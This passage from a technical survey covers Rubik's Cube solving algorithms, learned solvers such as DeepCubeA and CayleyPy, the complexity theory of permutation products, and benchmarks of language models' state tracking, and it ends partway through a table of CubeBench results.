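Thistlethwaite's 52-move method solved a cube in four stages, each moving it into a smaller subgroup. In 1992 Herbert Kociemba cut the stages to two, using the subgroup that Rokicki and colleagues later used for their 20-move proof.

Phase 1 brings the cube into this subgroup. Kociemba's page *The Two-Phase Algorithm Coordinates* describes a cube in this phase with three numbers, which represent the corner twist (2,187 possibilities), the edge flip (2,048) and the set of places occupied by the four middle-layer edges (495). Multiplying these counts gives the 2,217,093,120 cosets mentioned earlier. Phase 2 solves the cube with only the ten moves that stay inside the subgroup. Michael Reid proved in 1995 that phase 1 never needs more than 12 moves and phase 2 never more than 18.

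The shortest phase 1 often leads to a long phase 2, so the program continues to try other ways to reach the subgroup and keeps the shortest complete solution it finds. Kociemba's *The Performance of the Two-Phase-Algorithm* gives results for a million random cubes, solved at about 30,000 an hour. None took more than 20 moves, and 83 percent took exactly 20, roughly two more than the minimum for a typical cube. A few positions take the method much longer to solve within 20 moves, and one took 16 minutes.

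### Learning backwards from the solved cube

In *Solving the Rubik's Cube Without Human Knowledge*, McAleer, Shmakov and colleagues (2018) set out to build a solver that needed no hand-made tables. Reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by collecting rewards, normally starts with random play. On the cube, only the solved position earns a reward, and random turns almost never reach it. Their program, DeepCube, therefore generated its training cubes by scrambling a solved one, so that some were only a few turns from the solution.

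For each training cube, the program tries all 12 quarter turns. A turn scores 1 if it solves the cube and −1 otherwise, and the program adds the network's current estimate of the new position's value. The network then learns to predict the highest total and the turn that produced it. Training sometimes went wrong until McAleer and colleagues gave more weight to cubes with shorter scrambles. Training took 44 hours on three graphics processors (GPUs) and covered about 8 billion cubes, including repeats.

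To solve a cube, DeepCube builds a tree of positions and mostly explores the branches that the network rates highly. It solved all 640 test cubes, with a median solution length of 30 quarter turns and a median time of 10 minutes. Kociemba's method took less than a second per cube, but DeepCube's solution was as short or shorter on 55 percent of them. Korf's method, which finds shortest solutions, took more than six days on one of these cubes, so DeepCube was compared with it on 100 cubes scrambled with only 15 moves. DeepCube matched Korf's solution length on 74 percent of them. This comparison is rough, because Korf's program counted a half turn as one move.

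### DeepCubeA

Agostinelli, McAleer and colleagues replaced both the training target and the search. Their network estimates only the number of moves left, written J(s) for a position s. The solved position has J = 0, and the program updates every other estimate by looking one move ahead:

J′(s) = the smallest value of 1 + J(t), over all positions t one move from s

A table is enough to show this on the ring of three pancakes. Every estimate starts at 0. After one round of updates, the estimate for all five unsorted stacks is 1. After two rounds, it is still 1 for the neighbours of the sorted stack, 2 1 3 and 3 2 1, and 2 for the other three. After three rounds, the estimate for 1 3 2 is 3, and every estimate equals the true distance. The correct values spread outwards from the sorted stack by one flip per round.

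The cube has too many positions to store J in a table, so DeepCubeA's network approximates it. Each training cube was scrambled from the solved state with between 1 and 30 random moves, and the network learned the positions near solved first. A second copy of the network supplied the training targets. The program updated this copy only when the training error was small, because updating it at every step sometimes made training unstable. Training took 36 hours and 10 billion cubes, with two GPUs for the network and six for generating data.

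To solve a cube, DeepCubeA uses a version of A* search. A* keeps a list of the positions it has reached and repeatedly explores from the one with the lowest score. DeepCubeA's score is

f = λg + h,

where g is the number of moves made so far and h is the network's estimate of the moves left. Ordinary A* sets λ to 1, but DeepCubeA used 0.6 for the cube. Suppose one position is 10 moves into the search with an estimated 8 to go, and another is 4 moves in with 13 to go. Ordinary A* scores them 18 and 17 and explores the second, while DeepCubeA scores them 14 and 15.4 and explores the first. A smaller λ generally shortens the search and lengthens the solution. DeepCubeA also explores from the 10,000 best positions at once, because GPUs evaluate large batches efficiently.

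The test set had 1,000 cubes, each scrambled with at least 1,000 moves. DeepCubeA solved them all. Its solutions averaged 21.50 quarter turns, while the shortest possible solutions averaged 20.64. It found a shortest solution for 60.3 percent of the cubes, and its solution was two moves too long for 36.4 percent and four too long for 3.3 percent. The excess is always even because of the parity rule for quarter turns.

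Agostinelli and colleagues also trained networks for sliding-tile puzzles, in which numbered tiles move into a gap, and for Lights Out, in which pressing a light switches it and its neighbours. This table compares DeepCubeA with solvers that guarantee the shortest solution:

| Puzzle | Shortest solution found | DeepCubeA's mean time | Optimal solver's mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubik's Cube | 60.3% | 24 s | 2.2 s |
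| Rubik's Cube, three positions at distance 26 | 100% | 19 s | 13,561 s |
| 15 tiles | 99.4% | 10 s | 0.002 s |
| 15 tiles, the 17 hardest positions | 17.6% | 69 s | 1 s |
| 24 tiles | 97.0% | 19 s | 4,240 s |
| 35 tiles | unknown | 28 s | none practical |
| 48 tiles | unknown | 74 s | none practical |
| Lights Out, 7 × 7 | 100% | 3 s | not reported |

On typical cubes the hand-built solver is faster and always right, so the network's advantage there is that it uses 0.06 gigabytes of memory instead of 182. For larger sliding puzzles, the exact search becomes impractical, while DeepCubeA still finishes in about a minute. DeepCubeA also solved all 1,000 test levels of Sokoban, a game of pushing boxes onto targets. Pushes can be irreversible, so the program made training positions by pulling boxes away from the targets.

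The network's estimates are not admissible. Agostinelli and colleagues compared them with exact distances for 100,000 cubes and found that about a third were too high, though only 2.6 percent by more than one move. A* is therefore not guaranteed to find a shortest solution, though it often does. Imitating the true distances more closely didn't reliably help. A network trained on distances from Rokicki's solver was more accurate than DeepCubeA on cubes scrambled with 20 or more moves, but it was worse at solving cubes scrambled with fewer moves when the search simply followed its estimates.

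### Simpler training targets

In *Self-Supervision is All You Need for Solving Rubik's Cube*, Takano (2021) dropped the value update and trained a network to predict the last scramble move from the scrambled cube. The solver then undoes that move. This works because a given short sequence of moves is more likely to come up at random than a given long one, so the moves that most often lead to a position tend to lie on short routes to it.

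Takano solves cubes with beam search. At each step, the program extends every candidate route by one move, ranks the results by the product of the network's probabilities, and keeps a fixed number of the best. With 262,144 routes (2¹⁸), it solved all 1,000 of DeepCubeA's test cubes, 69.6 percent of them in the fewest possible moves. Takano counts 2 billion training examples against DeepCubeA's 10 billion, but each of Takano's is a whole scramble of 26 positions, so the network saw 52 billion positions. The saving therefore comes from the simpler method, not from less data.

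*A Machine Learning Approach That Beats Large Rubik's Cubes* (Chervov, Khoruzhii and colleagues, 2025) combines beam search with a network trained on another simple target. Its software, CayleyPy, takes random walks from the solved position that never immediately undo a move, and trains the network to predict how many steps the walk took to reach each position. The network has residual blocks, groups of layers whose input is added to their output, which makes deep networks easier to train.

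The average number of steps a walk takes to reach a state can differ from the state's true distance. With three pancakes, a walk that never undoes its last flip must keep going round the ring in one direction. If walks stop after three flips, the stack 2 1 3 always appears after one flip, 3 1 2 after two and 1 3 2 after three, which are the true distances. If walks last five flips, 2 1 3 appears after one flip in one direction and five in the other, an average of three. Every other unsorted stack also averages three, so the network would learn nothing about distance. On the cube, different routes take far longer to meet again. Chervov and colleagues used walks of up to 26 moves for the 3 × 3 × 3 cube and didn't test other lengths.

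Here are the results on DeepCubeA's 1,000 cubes:

| Solver | Shortest solution found | Mean quarter turns |
|---|---|---|
| Rokicki's optimal solver | 100% | 20.64 |
| DeepCubeA, as published | 60.3% | 21.50 |
| DeepCubeA, updated version | 65.0% | 21.35 |
| Takano, beam of 2¹⁸ | 69.6% | 21.26 |
| CayleyPy, one network, beam of 2¹⁸ | 75.4% | 21.14 |
| CayleyPy, one network, beam of 2²⁴ | 97.3% | 20.69 |
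| CayleyPy, best of 26 networks, beam of 2²⁴ | 98.4% | 20.67 |

On the same hardware and with the same beam width of 2¹⁸, CayleyPy took 11 seconds per cube and Takano's solver took 288. With the widest beam, even a network with a single hidden layer found the shortest solution to 90.4 percent of the cubes. Using many networks helps because each learns from different random walks and makes different mistakes.

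CayleyPy was also the first learned solver for larger cubes. Chervov and colleagues compared it with the best entries from a 2023 Christmas contest on the data-science site Kaggle, where more than a thousand teams looked for short solutions to puzzles. CayleyPy beat the best entry for every 3 × 3 × 3, 4 × 4 × 4 and 5 × 5 × 5 cube they tested. On the 43 4 × 4 × 4 cubes, it averaged 46.51 moves with 29 networks, against 53.49 for the best entries. On the 19 5 × 5 × 5 cubes, it averaged 92.16 moves with 69 networks, against 96.58.

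Chervov and colleagues point out that 46.51 is below the conjectured diameter for size 4, which is 48. This is weak evidence that the solutions are good, because the average distance has to be below the diameter anyway. It is unknown how far these solutions are from the shortest ones.

Beyond about 8 billion training positions, more data barely shortened solutions, and this plateau came at a similar point for 3 × 3 × 3 and 4 × 4 × 4 cubes. The slides for a later version, *A machine learning approach that beats Rubik's cubes* (2025), report runs with 524 billion positions, which took more than seven days. They cut the average solution from 49.3 to 48.56 moves for one network and from 49.74 to 49.46 for another, but one of the two solved fewer cubes than before. Widening the beam from about a million positions to 17 million helped much more, cutting the average on 20 cubes of size 4 from 55.3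 to 50.6 moves.

Kaggle's top teams solved far larger cubes, up to 33 × 33 × 33, without a neural network. Chervov and colleagues explain that these teams first found sequences that move only a few stickers and treated them as new moves. With such moves, the number of misplaced stickers becomes a useful guide to the distance from the solved state. Nobody knows how to find such sequences efficiently for an arbitrary set of moves.

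### Searching less

Some newer methods try to learn a better guide so that the program searches less. In *Contrastive Representations for Temporal Reasoning*, Ziarko, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025) trained a network to map positions into an abstract space where positions a few moves apart are close together. Always moving to the neighbouring position closest to the solved cube in that space solved every test cube, but it took about 400 moves on average. Adding a search shortened the solutions but left some cubes unsolved within the limit of 6,000 positions.

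Morozov, Maksimov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Shortest Paths with Generative Flow Networks*, train two sets of move probabilities together. One scrambles a solved cube and decides when to stop, aiming to make every position equally likely. The other unscrambles it. For any route from the solved cube to a position s, the two must agree:

P(scrambling along the route and stopping at s) = (1/N) × P(unscrambling s along the same route),

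where N is the number of positions. Unscrambling a position can't take fewer moves than its distance, so the average route is at least as long as the average distance. The two are equal only if every route is a shortest one. Morozov and colleagues prove this for general graphs, which turns the search for shortest solutions into the task of making the average route as short as possible.

Training adds a penalty for positions where the scrambler rarely stops. The scrambler should be equally likely to end at every position, so a low chance of stopping at one means that many routes pass through it on the way elsewhere. The penalty only approximates the condition in the theorem, so a trained network is not guaranteed to find the shortest solutions.

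The first test of the method was sorting a row with neighbour swaps, which bubble sort already does in the fewest moves. The network for 20 objects trained for 15 minutes on one GPU, using about a billion of the 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible arrangements. Guided by this network, a beam search that kept only four routes at each step found a shortest solution for all 500 test arrangements.

On cubes, the new method's main advantage was that it needed a narrower beam. It solved every 4 × 4 × 4 test cube with 4,096 routes, while CayleyPy needed 262,144. With about two million routes each, CayleyPy's solutions were slightly shorter, at 53.53 moves to the new method's 53.88, but it took 331 seconds per cube instead of 51. CayleyPy has to evaluate all 24 neighbours of each position, while the flow network rates all 24 moves in one evaluation. On the 3 × 3 × 3 cube with 2¹⁸ routes, the two averaged 21.15 and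 21.20 moves.

In *GPU-Accelerated A* Search with Deep Neural Network Heuristics*, Soltani and Agostinelli (2026) also cut search time by running a whole DeepCubeA-style search, not just its network, on one GPU. The mean time for 100 cubes fell from 71.4 seconds to 5.9, and the average solution stayed at 21.28 moves.

### What this means for a test

Programs already solve these puzzles, so a language model's score is hard to interpret unless the tester states which tools the model could use. A model that can run code can write or install a solver, in which case the score reflects programming. A model given a solver only has to pass it the right position, so its score reflects careful copying.

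Without code, a model can't carry out these methods in its chain of thought. DeepCubeA generated about 6.6 million positions per cube, and writing each one out as 54 stickers would take more than 350 million symbols. The model needs a method with little search, such as the beginner's method, which takes about 100 moves according to Ziarko and colleagues. A tight move limit would rule out the beginner's method. Testers should therefore report the move limit, the amount of text allowed and any tools with the score.

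Learned solvers are also a poor source of distance labels, since their solutions give only an upper limit on the minimum number of moves. Using DeepCubeA's solution lengths as labels for its 1,000 test cubes would have made 397 labels too high. With CayleyPy's best result, 16 would still have been wrong. The network's raw distance estimate is worse evidence, since it can be too high or too low and comes with no sequence of moves to check.

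For the 3 × 3 × 3 cube, Rokicki's solver can prove in seconds the minimum number of moves needed to solve a typical position, but no practical solver does this for the 4 × 4 × 4 cube.

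## Can language models compute long products of permutations?

Computing a product of permutations needs no search, because a solver that writes down the arrangement after every move can work through a thousand moves in a thousand easy steps. Three language models did this without a mistake in tests from November 2026. When a model has to answer immediately, without writing anything down, it can fail on a product of just two moves. A theorem about permutations of five objects explains part of this gap, but not the failures on such short products.

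### Groups where counting is enough

With three pancakes, a solver doesn't have to follow the moves in order. Let t stand for r2 r3, which brings the bottom pancake to the top and turns 1 2 3 into 3 1 2. Doing r2 and then t has the same effect as undoing t and then doing r2, since both amount to r3. An r2 can therefore move past a t if the t changes direction. Take the word

t r2 t t r2

The last two t's come after one r2, so they count backwards. One step forward and two back leave one step back, and the two r2's cancel, so the product is the inverse of t, which is 2 3 1. The solver only needs to track whether the number of r2's is odd or even, and the number of forward t's minus backward t's, modulo 3. This works for any word of flips because r3 equals r2 t.

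Such groups are the soluble, or solvable, groups mentioned earlier. The full definition uses the commutator of two moves a and b, which is a b a⁻¹ b⁻¹, where a⁻¹ is the inverse of a. It equals the identity exactly when the order of a and b doesn't matter. The commutators of a group generate another group, the commutators of that group generate another, and so on. The original group is solvable if this process eventually reaches a group containing only the identity.

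For three objects, the groups in this sequence have 6, 3 and 1 members, and for four objects they have 24, 12, 4 and 1. For five objects they have 120, 60, 60 and so on, because the commutators of the 60 even permutations generate all 60 again. Five is the smallest number of objects for which the sequence never reaches 1.

### Barrington's theorem

In 1986 David Barrington showed that moves on five objects can carry out logic, precisely because their group is not solvable. Take two moves that each send all five objects round a single cycle:

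α = (1,2,3,4,5) and β = (1,3,5,4,2)

As before, (1,2,3,4,5) sends 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and so on, and 5 back to 1. Suppose x and y are statements that may be true or false. Four instructions work out whether both are true:

1. If x is true, apply α.
2. If y is true, apply β.
3. If x is true, apply α⁻¹.
4. If y is true, apply β⁻¹.

If x is false, only β and β⁻¹ can remain, and they cancel. If y is false, α and α⁻¹ likewise cancel. If both are true, the product is the commutator α β α⁻¹ β⁻¹, which is (1,3,2,5,4). The objects therefore move if and only if "x and y" is true.

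The result is again a cycle through all five objects, so it can serve as the α or β of a larger formula. Renaming the objects turns any such cycle into any other. To compute "not x", the program adds the inverse of the cycle at the end, so the objects stay in place when x is true and move when it is false. "And" and "not" together can express every logical formula.

Each level of nesting makes the word four times as long, so a formula nested d levels deep needs at most 4ᵈ moves. For example, joining 1,024 statements in pairs by "and" takes ten levels, which gives 4¹⁰ (about a million) moves, the square of the number of statements.

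The construction fails with three objects. Every commutator of their permutations is t, t⁻¹ or the identity, and the commutator of any two of these is the identity, so the second level produces the identity regardless of the input. With four objects, this happens at the third level.

NC¹ is the class of problems that circuits can solve with depth logarithmic in the input length and gates that each read at most two signals. Barrington's construction turns any such circuit into a product of permutations of five objects, with length polynomial in the input length. A method for computing these products would therefore solve every problem in NC¹. The product task is also in NC¹, and so complete for the class, because a circuit can multiply neighbouring permutations in pairs, then multiply the results in pairs, and so on. Fujii and Yamakita (2026) note in *Non-Commutative State Tracking with Input-Dependent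 Low-Rank Updates in Mamba-3* that computing products is NC¹-complete for every fixed finite group that is not solvable.

Another class, TC⁰, covers circuits whose depth is fixed regardless of input length, but whose gates can count any number of signals at once. Counting is enough to compute products in a solvable group, so products of permutations of three or four objects belong to TC⁰. Most theorists believe that TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹, in which case products of permutations of five objects lie outside it. Papers from November 2026 still treat this as an unproven conjecture.

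### What follows for a transformer

Most current language models are transformers, which pass text through a fixed number of layers. In each layer, every token (a word or piece of a word) collects information from the tokens before it. In 2023 William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that a single pass through a transformer can be computed in TC⁰ if the precision of its numbers grows only with the logarithm of the input length. If TC⁰ cannot compute long products of permutations of five objects, as is conjectured, then any given transformer that answers in one pass must get some of these products wrong.

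*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (Petty, Merrill and Sabharwal, 2026) shows that, if the conjecture holds, an idealised transformer that takes exact averages over positions can compute products of every length for solvable groups and no others. The construction uses eight layers for each stage of counting, so three pancakes, which need two stages, take sixteen layers.

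Written steps remove the limit because the model makes a new pass for every token it writes, and each pass can read the earlier tokens. If the model writes the arrangement after every move, each pass needs only the last arrangement and the next move. For five objects, a table of 120 × 120 = 14,400 products covers every case. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a chain of thought proportional in length to the input is enough for any task with a fixed number of states.

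*Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) proves that a chain of thought doesn't help if its length grows only logarithmically with the input length. There are few enough such chains that a circuit can check them all in parallel and accept if any one passes, which adds only two levels to its depth. The proof doesn't show how long a chain must be to help.

None of this predicts a score on a finite test, because the theorem concerns words of unlimited length. A transformer with enough layers could multiply 1,000 moves in ten rounds of pairing. The theorem also concerns what some setting of the parameters could compute, while a score depends on the setting that training finds. It does not explain a failure on two moves, since a table of 14,400 entries is small for a modern model.

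### What transformers learn from examples

Li and colleagues examined the internals of transformers that had learned the task and found two mechanisms. They generated a million sequences of 100 moves for three objects and another million for five, and trained models to give the arrangement after every move in a single pass. Most of the models started from Pythia-160M, a small language model.

In the associative mechanism, each layer multiplies the products of neighbouring stretches of the word. After one layer, the position of the eighth move holds the product of moves 7 and 8, after two layers the product of moves 5 to 8, and after three the product of all eight. The stretch covered doubles with each layer, so a word of 100 moves takes seven layers. In the parity-associative mechanism, early layers compute whether the arrangement is even or odd, and later layers find the rest by similar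 doubling.

To tell the mechanisms apart, Li and colleagues ran a model on a word and then on a copy with a different first move. They copied the model's internal values from the first run into the second, at one layer and for every position up to a chosen point, and checked whether this restored the original answer. The stretch they needed to copy roughly doubled with each layer, whereas it would have grown by one position per layer if the model had applied one move per layer. In the parity models, copying a stretch of intermediate length restored part of the answer but not its parity.

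Other tests supported this result. Simple classifiers trained on each layer's values could read the parity from early layers in the parity models, but only from the last layer or not at all in the associative models. Both groups were almost perfect on words up to about the training length, and then their accuracy dropped steeply. In the parity models, the parity stayed correct for longer words than the full arrangement did. In the associative models, both failed at the same length, which was usually longer than in the parity models.

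The evidence is limited because other mechanisms could leave the same traces. But it counts against step-by-step simulation and the counting method, which the models didn't use even for three objects. The order of the training data alone sometimes determined which mechanism a model learned. Training on parity first pushed models towards the parity mechanism, including models that would otherwise have learned the associative one.

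Written steps also reduce the number of examples needed. *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* measured this on sums of up to 20 numbers modulo 5, which is the product task for a solvable group. A transformer needed about 1,700 examples when it wrote the running totals after the input, and about 2 million when it had to give each total as the number arrived, without being able to use its earlier answers. When the training examples gave only the final total, transformers learned little beyond the smallest cases. They seemed to learn a separate method for each length, since examples of one length helped little or not at all with others.

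Generalizing to more objects can be easier than generalizing to longer words. In *Learning the symmetric group*, Petschack, Garbali and de Gier (2025) trained a transformer on words that moved at most 10 of 25 objects, and it then predicted products involving all 25 with almost no errors. All the words had 24 swaps, so the result doesn't show that the method would work on longer words.

Some newer designs keep a running state instead of looking back over the text, but not every update rule can track permutations. Fujii and Yamakita tested Mamba-3, whose standard update leaves out the kind of mixing that makes the order of moves matter. They trained models on sequences of 64 swaps, each exchanging two neighbours in a row of five objects. The sequence's length fixes the parity of the result, so only 60 of the 120 arrangements are possible and random guessing scores about 1.7 percent. A one-block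 model got 0.8 percent of final arrangements right. A four-block model got 53 percent, but only 2 percent at 128 swaps. One block with an added mixing term scored 100 percent at 64 swaps and 99.6 percent at 128, though it also failed on much longer sequences.

### Two moves at once, a thousand in steps

The models in those experiments had trained on thousands or millions of products. Lee (2026), in *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models*, gave general language models instructions for the task but no such training. Without visible reasoning, Qwen3.8-27B got 3 of 100 two-move products right. It usually copied the second move as its answer. When it wrote out intermediate steps, it got 96 of 100 right.

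With written steps, the same model also got 99 of 100 four-move words right, and every word of 8, 16 or 32 moves. It used about 230 to 250 tokens per move at those lengths. It made more errors on longer words, getting every intermediate arrangement right in 23 of 25 words of 64 moves, 6 of 8 words of 128 and 1 of 4 words of 256.

Kvinge saw the same effect while training PermuFormer, a model with 75 million parameters. Early versions struggled with questions whose answer is a single token, such as whether a permutation is even, but did better on a more laborious task whose answer has many tokens. Kvinge then trained the model to write a "witness" before some answers. For example, before giving the smallest number of neighbour swaps that produce a permutation, it wrote out a shortest sequence of those swaps. This substantially improved learning on the hard questions.

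For longer words, Lee wrote documents in Korean that place five people in five rooms and then list swaps, one per line, such as "X and Y swapped rooms". An answer counted only if all five final rooms were right. Ten models worked through five documents of 1,000 swaps, without running code:

| Model | Documents right, of 5 |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol | 5 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol, Gemini 4 Carbon | 4 |
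| Grok 4.7 | 1 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Luna, Qwen3.5-397B, Nemotron-3-Ultra | 0 |

One of the five documents happened to end with everyone in their original room, so a solver that answers "nobody moved" without reading anything scores 1. With an even number of swaps, each document has about a 1 in 60 chance of ending this way, and a set of five has about an 8 percent chance of including at least one. A tester can avoid this by discarding such documents.

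The successful models used many reasoning tokens. Sonnet 5.5 used a median of 3,092 for 100 swaps and 27,661 for 1,000, or about 28 to 31 per swap. GPT-6.1 Sol used 15,534 for 1,000 swaps. Nemotron-3-Ultra reached its limit of 32,768 tokens on every 1,000-swap document and never gave an answer.

Lee then had the model read the document 50 lines at a time and list who swapped with whom, and used a short program to multiply the swaps. All seven models that Lee tested this way at 100, 300 and 1,000 swaps got every document right. They included the four that had scored zero on their own and the older gpt-4.1-mini. For Sonnet 5.5, the median time per 1,000-swap document fell from 136 seconds to 10, and the cost fell by 55 percent.

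These scores measure reading, since the program did all the multiplication. The reading was also easy in this format. A fixed text pattern found every swap without a language model and, combined with the program, solved all 15 documents.

### Four levels of state tracking

Petty and colleagues built StateBench, a test with four kinds of update, of which swaps are the hardest. They generate a hard item first, then replace its swaps to make the three easier versions, so all four have the same number of variables, with updates in the same places.

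| Level | What an update does | Share of steps that can affect the answer (median) |
|---|---|---|
| r-trivial | Repeats the variable's first value | 8% |
| Aperiodic | Overwrites the variable with a new value | 8% |
| Soluble | Adds a number to the variable, modulo a fixed limit | 76% |
| General finite | Swaps two variables | 75% |

The items have 2, 4, 8 or 16 variables and 8 to 64,000 assignments. A swap takes three assignments, because one value moves through a temporary variable. The hardest items also contain 1 to 64 assignments that overwrite a variable with a new value, so they are not pure products of permutations.

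Petty and colleagues first trained models of 275 million parameters on items with 8 to 256 assignments. The transformers learned the two easiest levels within that range but didn't fully learn swaps, even at those lengths. Models built on Gated DeltaNet, which keeps a running state, learned all four levels and handled much longer items on the lower three. On swaps, the versions whose updates can reverse the sign of part of the state remained accurate up to about ten times the training length, while the others failed as soon as items exceeded that length.

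Four leading models then took the test without special training: Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. They did well on the two easy levels. On the two hard ones, accuracy fell as the inputs got longer and was no better than chance once they reached 10,000 to 64,000 tokens.

The theory doesn't explain why the scores split where they do. Additions modulo a fixed limit form a solvable group, so a transformer could in principle handle them in one pass, and the theory sets no such limit on swaps for models that write out their reasoning. Yet models failed on both levels together. On both, about three quarters of the steps can affect the answer, compared with 8 percent on the easy levels.

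Similar demands occur in ordinary programs. Petty and colleagues made the same measurement on CruxEval, a set of short Python functions, and found one cluster of programs where almost no step affects the output and another where almost every step does.

### How the wording changes the score

StateBench presents every item in six formats: program code, spreadsheet cells, painted cubes, people moving between rooms, coloured status lights, and "magic numbers" hidden in unrelated text. The updates are the same in every format, but small pretrained models were almost perfect on the easiest level in the magic-number format and near chance when the same items were written as spreadsheet instructions. Models with 7 billion parameters also handled longer items in the magic-number format. On swaps, these pretrained models were at chance in every format and at every length.

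*Debugging Code World Models* (Rahmani, 2026) tests language models on permutations written as Python assignments like "a, b, c = b, c, a", but with five variables. It compares OpenAI's GPT-5 with CWM, a model trained to imitate a running program by writing each executed line and then the value of every variable. Both models became less accurate as the number of assignments grew from 8 to 128, and CWM's accuracy collapsed beyond 64.

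Most of CWM's errors came from copying the next line incorrectly, which made every later state wrong. When Rahmani supplied the correct line at each step and left only the update to the model, CWM still scored 90 percent at 128 assignments. Like Lee's experiment, this test separates reading the moves from multiplying them, but here the model had trouble with the reading.

Kvinge's comparison shows how hard an unfamiliar notation can be, even when the prompt explains it. Three general models answered 150 items from PermuFormer's own test set without tools:

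| Objects | Claude 4.6 Sonnet | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | PermuFormer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 48% | 32% | 74% | 100% |
| 8 | 52% | 30% | 62% | 100% |
| 11 | 42% | 20% | 54% | 92% |

Besides products, this set includes tasks such as converting between notations and counting features of a permutation. Kvinge cautions that the comparison is imperfect, because PermuFormer had trained on this notation and the general models had not. The general models could use far more text, sometimes over 10,000 tokens for one question. Each score is based on 50 items, and newer models have replaced all three. The table is therefore weak evidence about how well current models multiply permutations. Among the algebraic operations, PermuFormer had the most trouble with commutators and other expressions that need several products in a row.

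### How small errors add up

Suppose a model handles each move correctly with probability p, independently of the others. The probability that it gets through L moves without an error is then

p × p × … × p = pᴸ

| Accuracy per move | 100 moves | 1,000 moves | 10,000 moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 0.004% | almost 0 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 99.99% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.999% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

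A model succeeds half the time at a length of about 0.69/(1 − p), or roughly 690 moves when its accuracy per move, p, is 99.9 percent. The table also helps with choosing a length, since words of 1,000 moves separate models with 99.9 and 99.99 percent accuracy per move by 53 percentage points, while words of 100 moves separate them by only 9.

The formula suits permutations because a single wrong move always makes the final arrangement wrong if the model does everything else correctly. Each later move is reversible, so it can't turn two different arrangements into the same one. Only a second mistake can cancel the first, so actual scores for five objects level off at one or two percent instead of reaching zero.

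One misread move can make the rest of a long product wrong, as happened with one of Lee's systems. The system combined a frozen model with 0.8 billion parameters, a small trained component that read each move, and a multiplication table outside the model. It read all 43,687 moves correctly in each of 299 test documents. In a second set of 299, it misread only one move, the 278th in one document, and the arrangement was wrong at all 43,410 positions from there to the end. To get 99 percent of such documents right, a system can misread only about one move in 4.3 million.

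Overwriting makes errors less likely to affect the answer, because a wrong value disappears when a new one replaces it. If 8 percent of 1,000 steps affect the answer, a model with 99.9 percent accuracy per step gets about 92 percent of items right. If 75 percent of the steps do, it gets about 47 percent. This could explain much of the gap between StateBench's easy and hard levels, even if a model handles single steps equally well at both.

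Assuming a constant p probably overestimates accuracy on long words. Qwen3.8-27B's scores imply about one error in 770 moves for words of 64 moves, one in 440 for words of 128, and one in 185 for words of 256. The last figure is very uncertain because it comes from only four words, but a rising error rate is what one would expect if models lose their place more often in longer texts.

### Why the two November studies seem to disagree

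Claude Opus 5.5 got all five of Lee's 1,000-swap documents right, but on StateBench it fell to chance on inputs of 10,000 to 64,000 tokens. The number of swaps doesn't obviously explain the difference. StateBench's longest items take about 15 tokens per assignment, so 64,000 tokens hold roughly 4,300 assignments, or at most about 1,400 swaps at three assignments each. The inputs on which models failed may therefore have contained fewer swaps than Lee's documents. However, StateBench spreads each swap over three lines instead of one and has up to 16 variables to follow instead of five people.

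The overwriting updates don't explain the lower scores either. They let a solver ignore a variable's previous value, which should make the items easier than pure swaps of the same length.

Output limits matter more. Lee reran some StateBench items with the benchmark's own prompt, at the models' default effort and with replies limited to 16,384 tokens. Opus 5.5 had needed about 24,900 reasoning tokens for 1,000 room swaps, so this limit would have cut it off on Lee's own documents too. Each score below is out of 30 items:

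| Model, level and input length | Right | Replies cut off | Right with four times the limit and high effort | Right when a program combined the updates | Right with a code tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5, soluble, 32,000 tokens | 17 | 13 | not tested | 29 | 30 |
| Opus 5.5, swaps, 32,000 tokens | 4 | 24 | not tested | 30 | 30 |
| GPT-6 Sol, soluble, 32,000 tokens | 1 | 2 | 4 | 30 | 25 |
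| GPT-6 Sol, swaps, 32,000 tokens | 0 | 4 | 1 | 30 | 27 |
| GPT-6 Luna, soluble, 16,000 tokens | 1 | 2 | 2 | 30 | 25 |
| GPT-6 Luna, swaps, 16,000 tokens | 2 | 0 | 2 | 29 | 24 |

Opus 5.5 was right on all 17 soluble items it finished, so only the limit lowered its score there. On swaps it finished only six items and got three right, which is too few to tell whether a higher limit would have helped.

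GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna did fail, since they finished nearly all their replies and hardly improved with more room and effort. Luna also got none of Lee's 1,000-swap documents right, so the two studies agree about that model. The Sol model that solved all five was a later version, GPT-6.1, so the studies did not test the same Sol model on both tasks.

Five documents are also too few to reliably predict accuracy on words ten times as long, since a perfect score is consistent with a true success rate as low as about 57 percent. If the true rate at 1,000 swaps is 57 percent, the formula predicts less than half a percent at 10,000, but if it is 99 percent, the formula predicts 90 percent.

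## Can language models solve scrambled puzzles?

A solving task requires the model to find the moves, which a product task gives in the prompt. The best language model in one 2025 test solved 15 of 20 Rubik's Cubes that were one to four moves from solved, and none of 20 that were eight or more moves away. When the testers gave it a solver program to call, it solved all 40.

The scores in this section are for models from 2025, so they don't show what current models can do. The newest, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and DeepSeek V3.2, came out at the end of that year, before the models that tracked a thousand room swaps in November 2026. All four studies use the Rubik's Cube or its 2 × 2 × 2 version, and none tests pancake sorting or sliding tiles.

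### Solving a cube by writing code

In *CubeBench*, Gao and colleagues give a model up to 20 rounds and 30 minutes to solve a simulated cube. In each round the model writes reasoning and Python code, the system runs the code, and the model reads the output. The code can read the cube's stickers as a string of 54 letters and make any number of 90-degree face turns. The model passes if every sticker ends up on its own face.

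The text version of the test has five cubes at each of eight distances. Gao and colleagues report the results in two groups, near cubes (distances 1 to 4) and far cubes (8, 12, 16 and 20), so each score is based on 20 cubes. GPT-5's score of 15 out of 20 is consistent with a true success rate of 53 to 89 percent, and a score of zero is consistent with a rate of up to 16 percent. Larger samples would have been expensive, since running GPT-5 once on all the text and picture versions used 59 million tokens and cost about $153.

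| Model | Near cubes, with code | Average turns per near cube, with code | Near cubes, no code | Far cubes, with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
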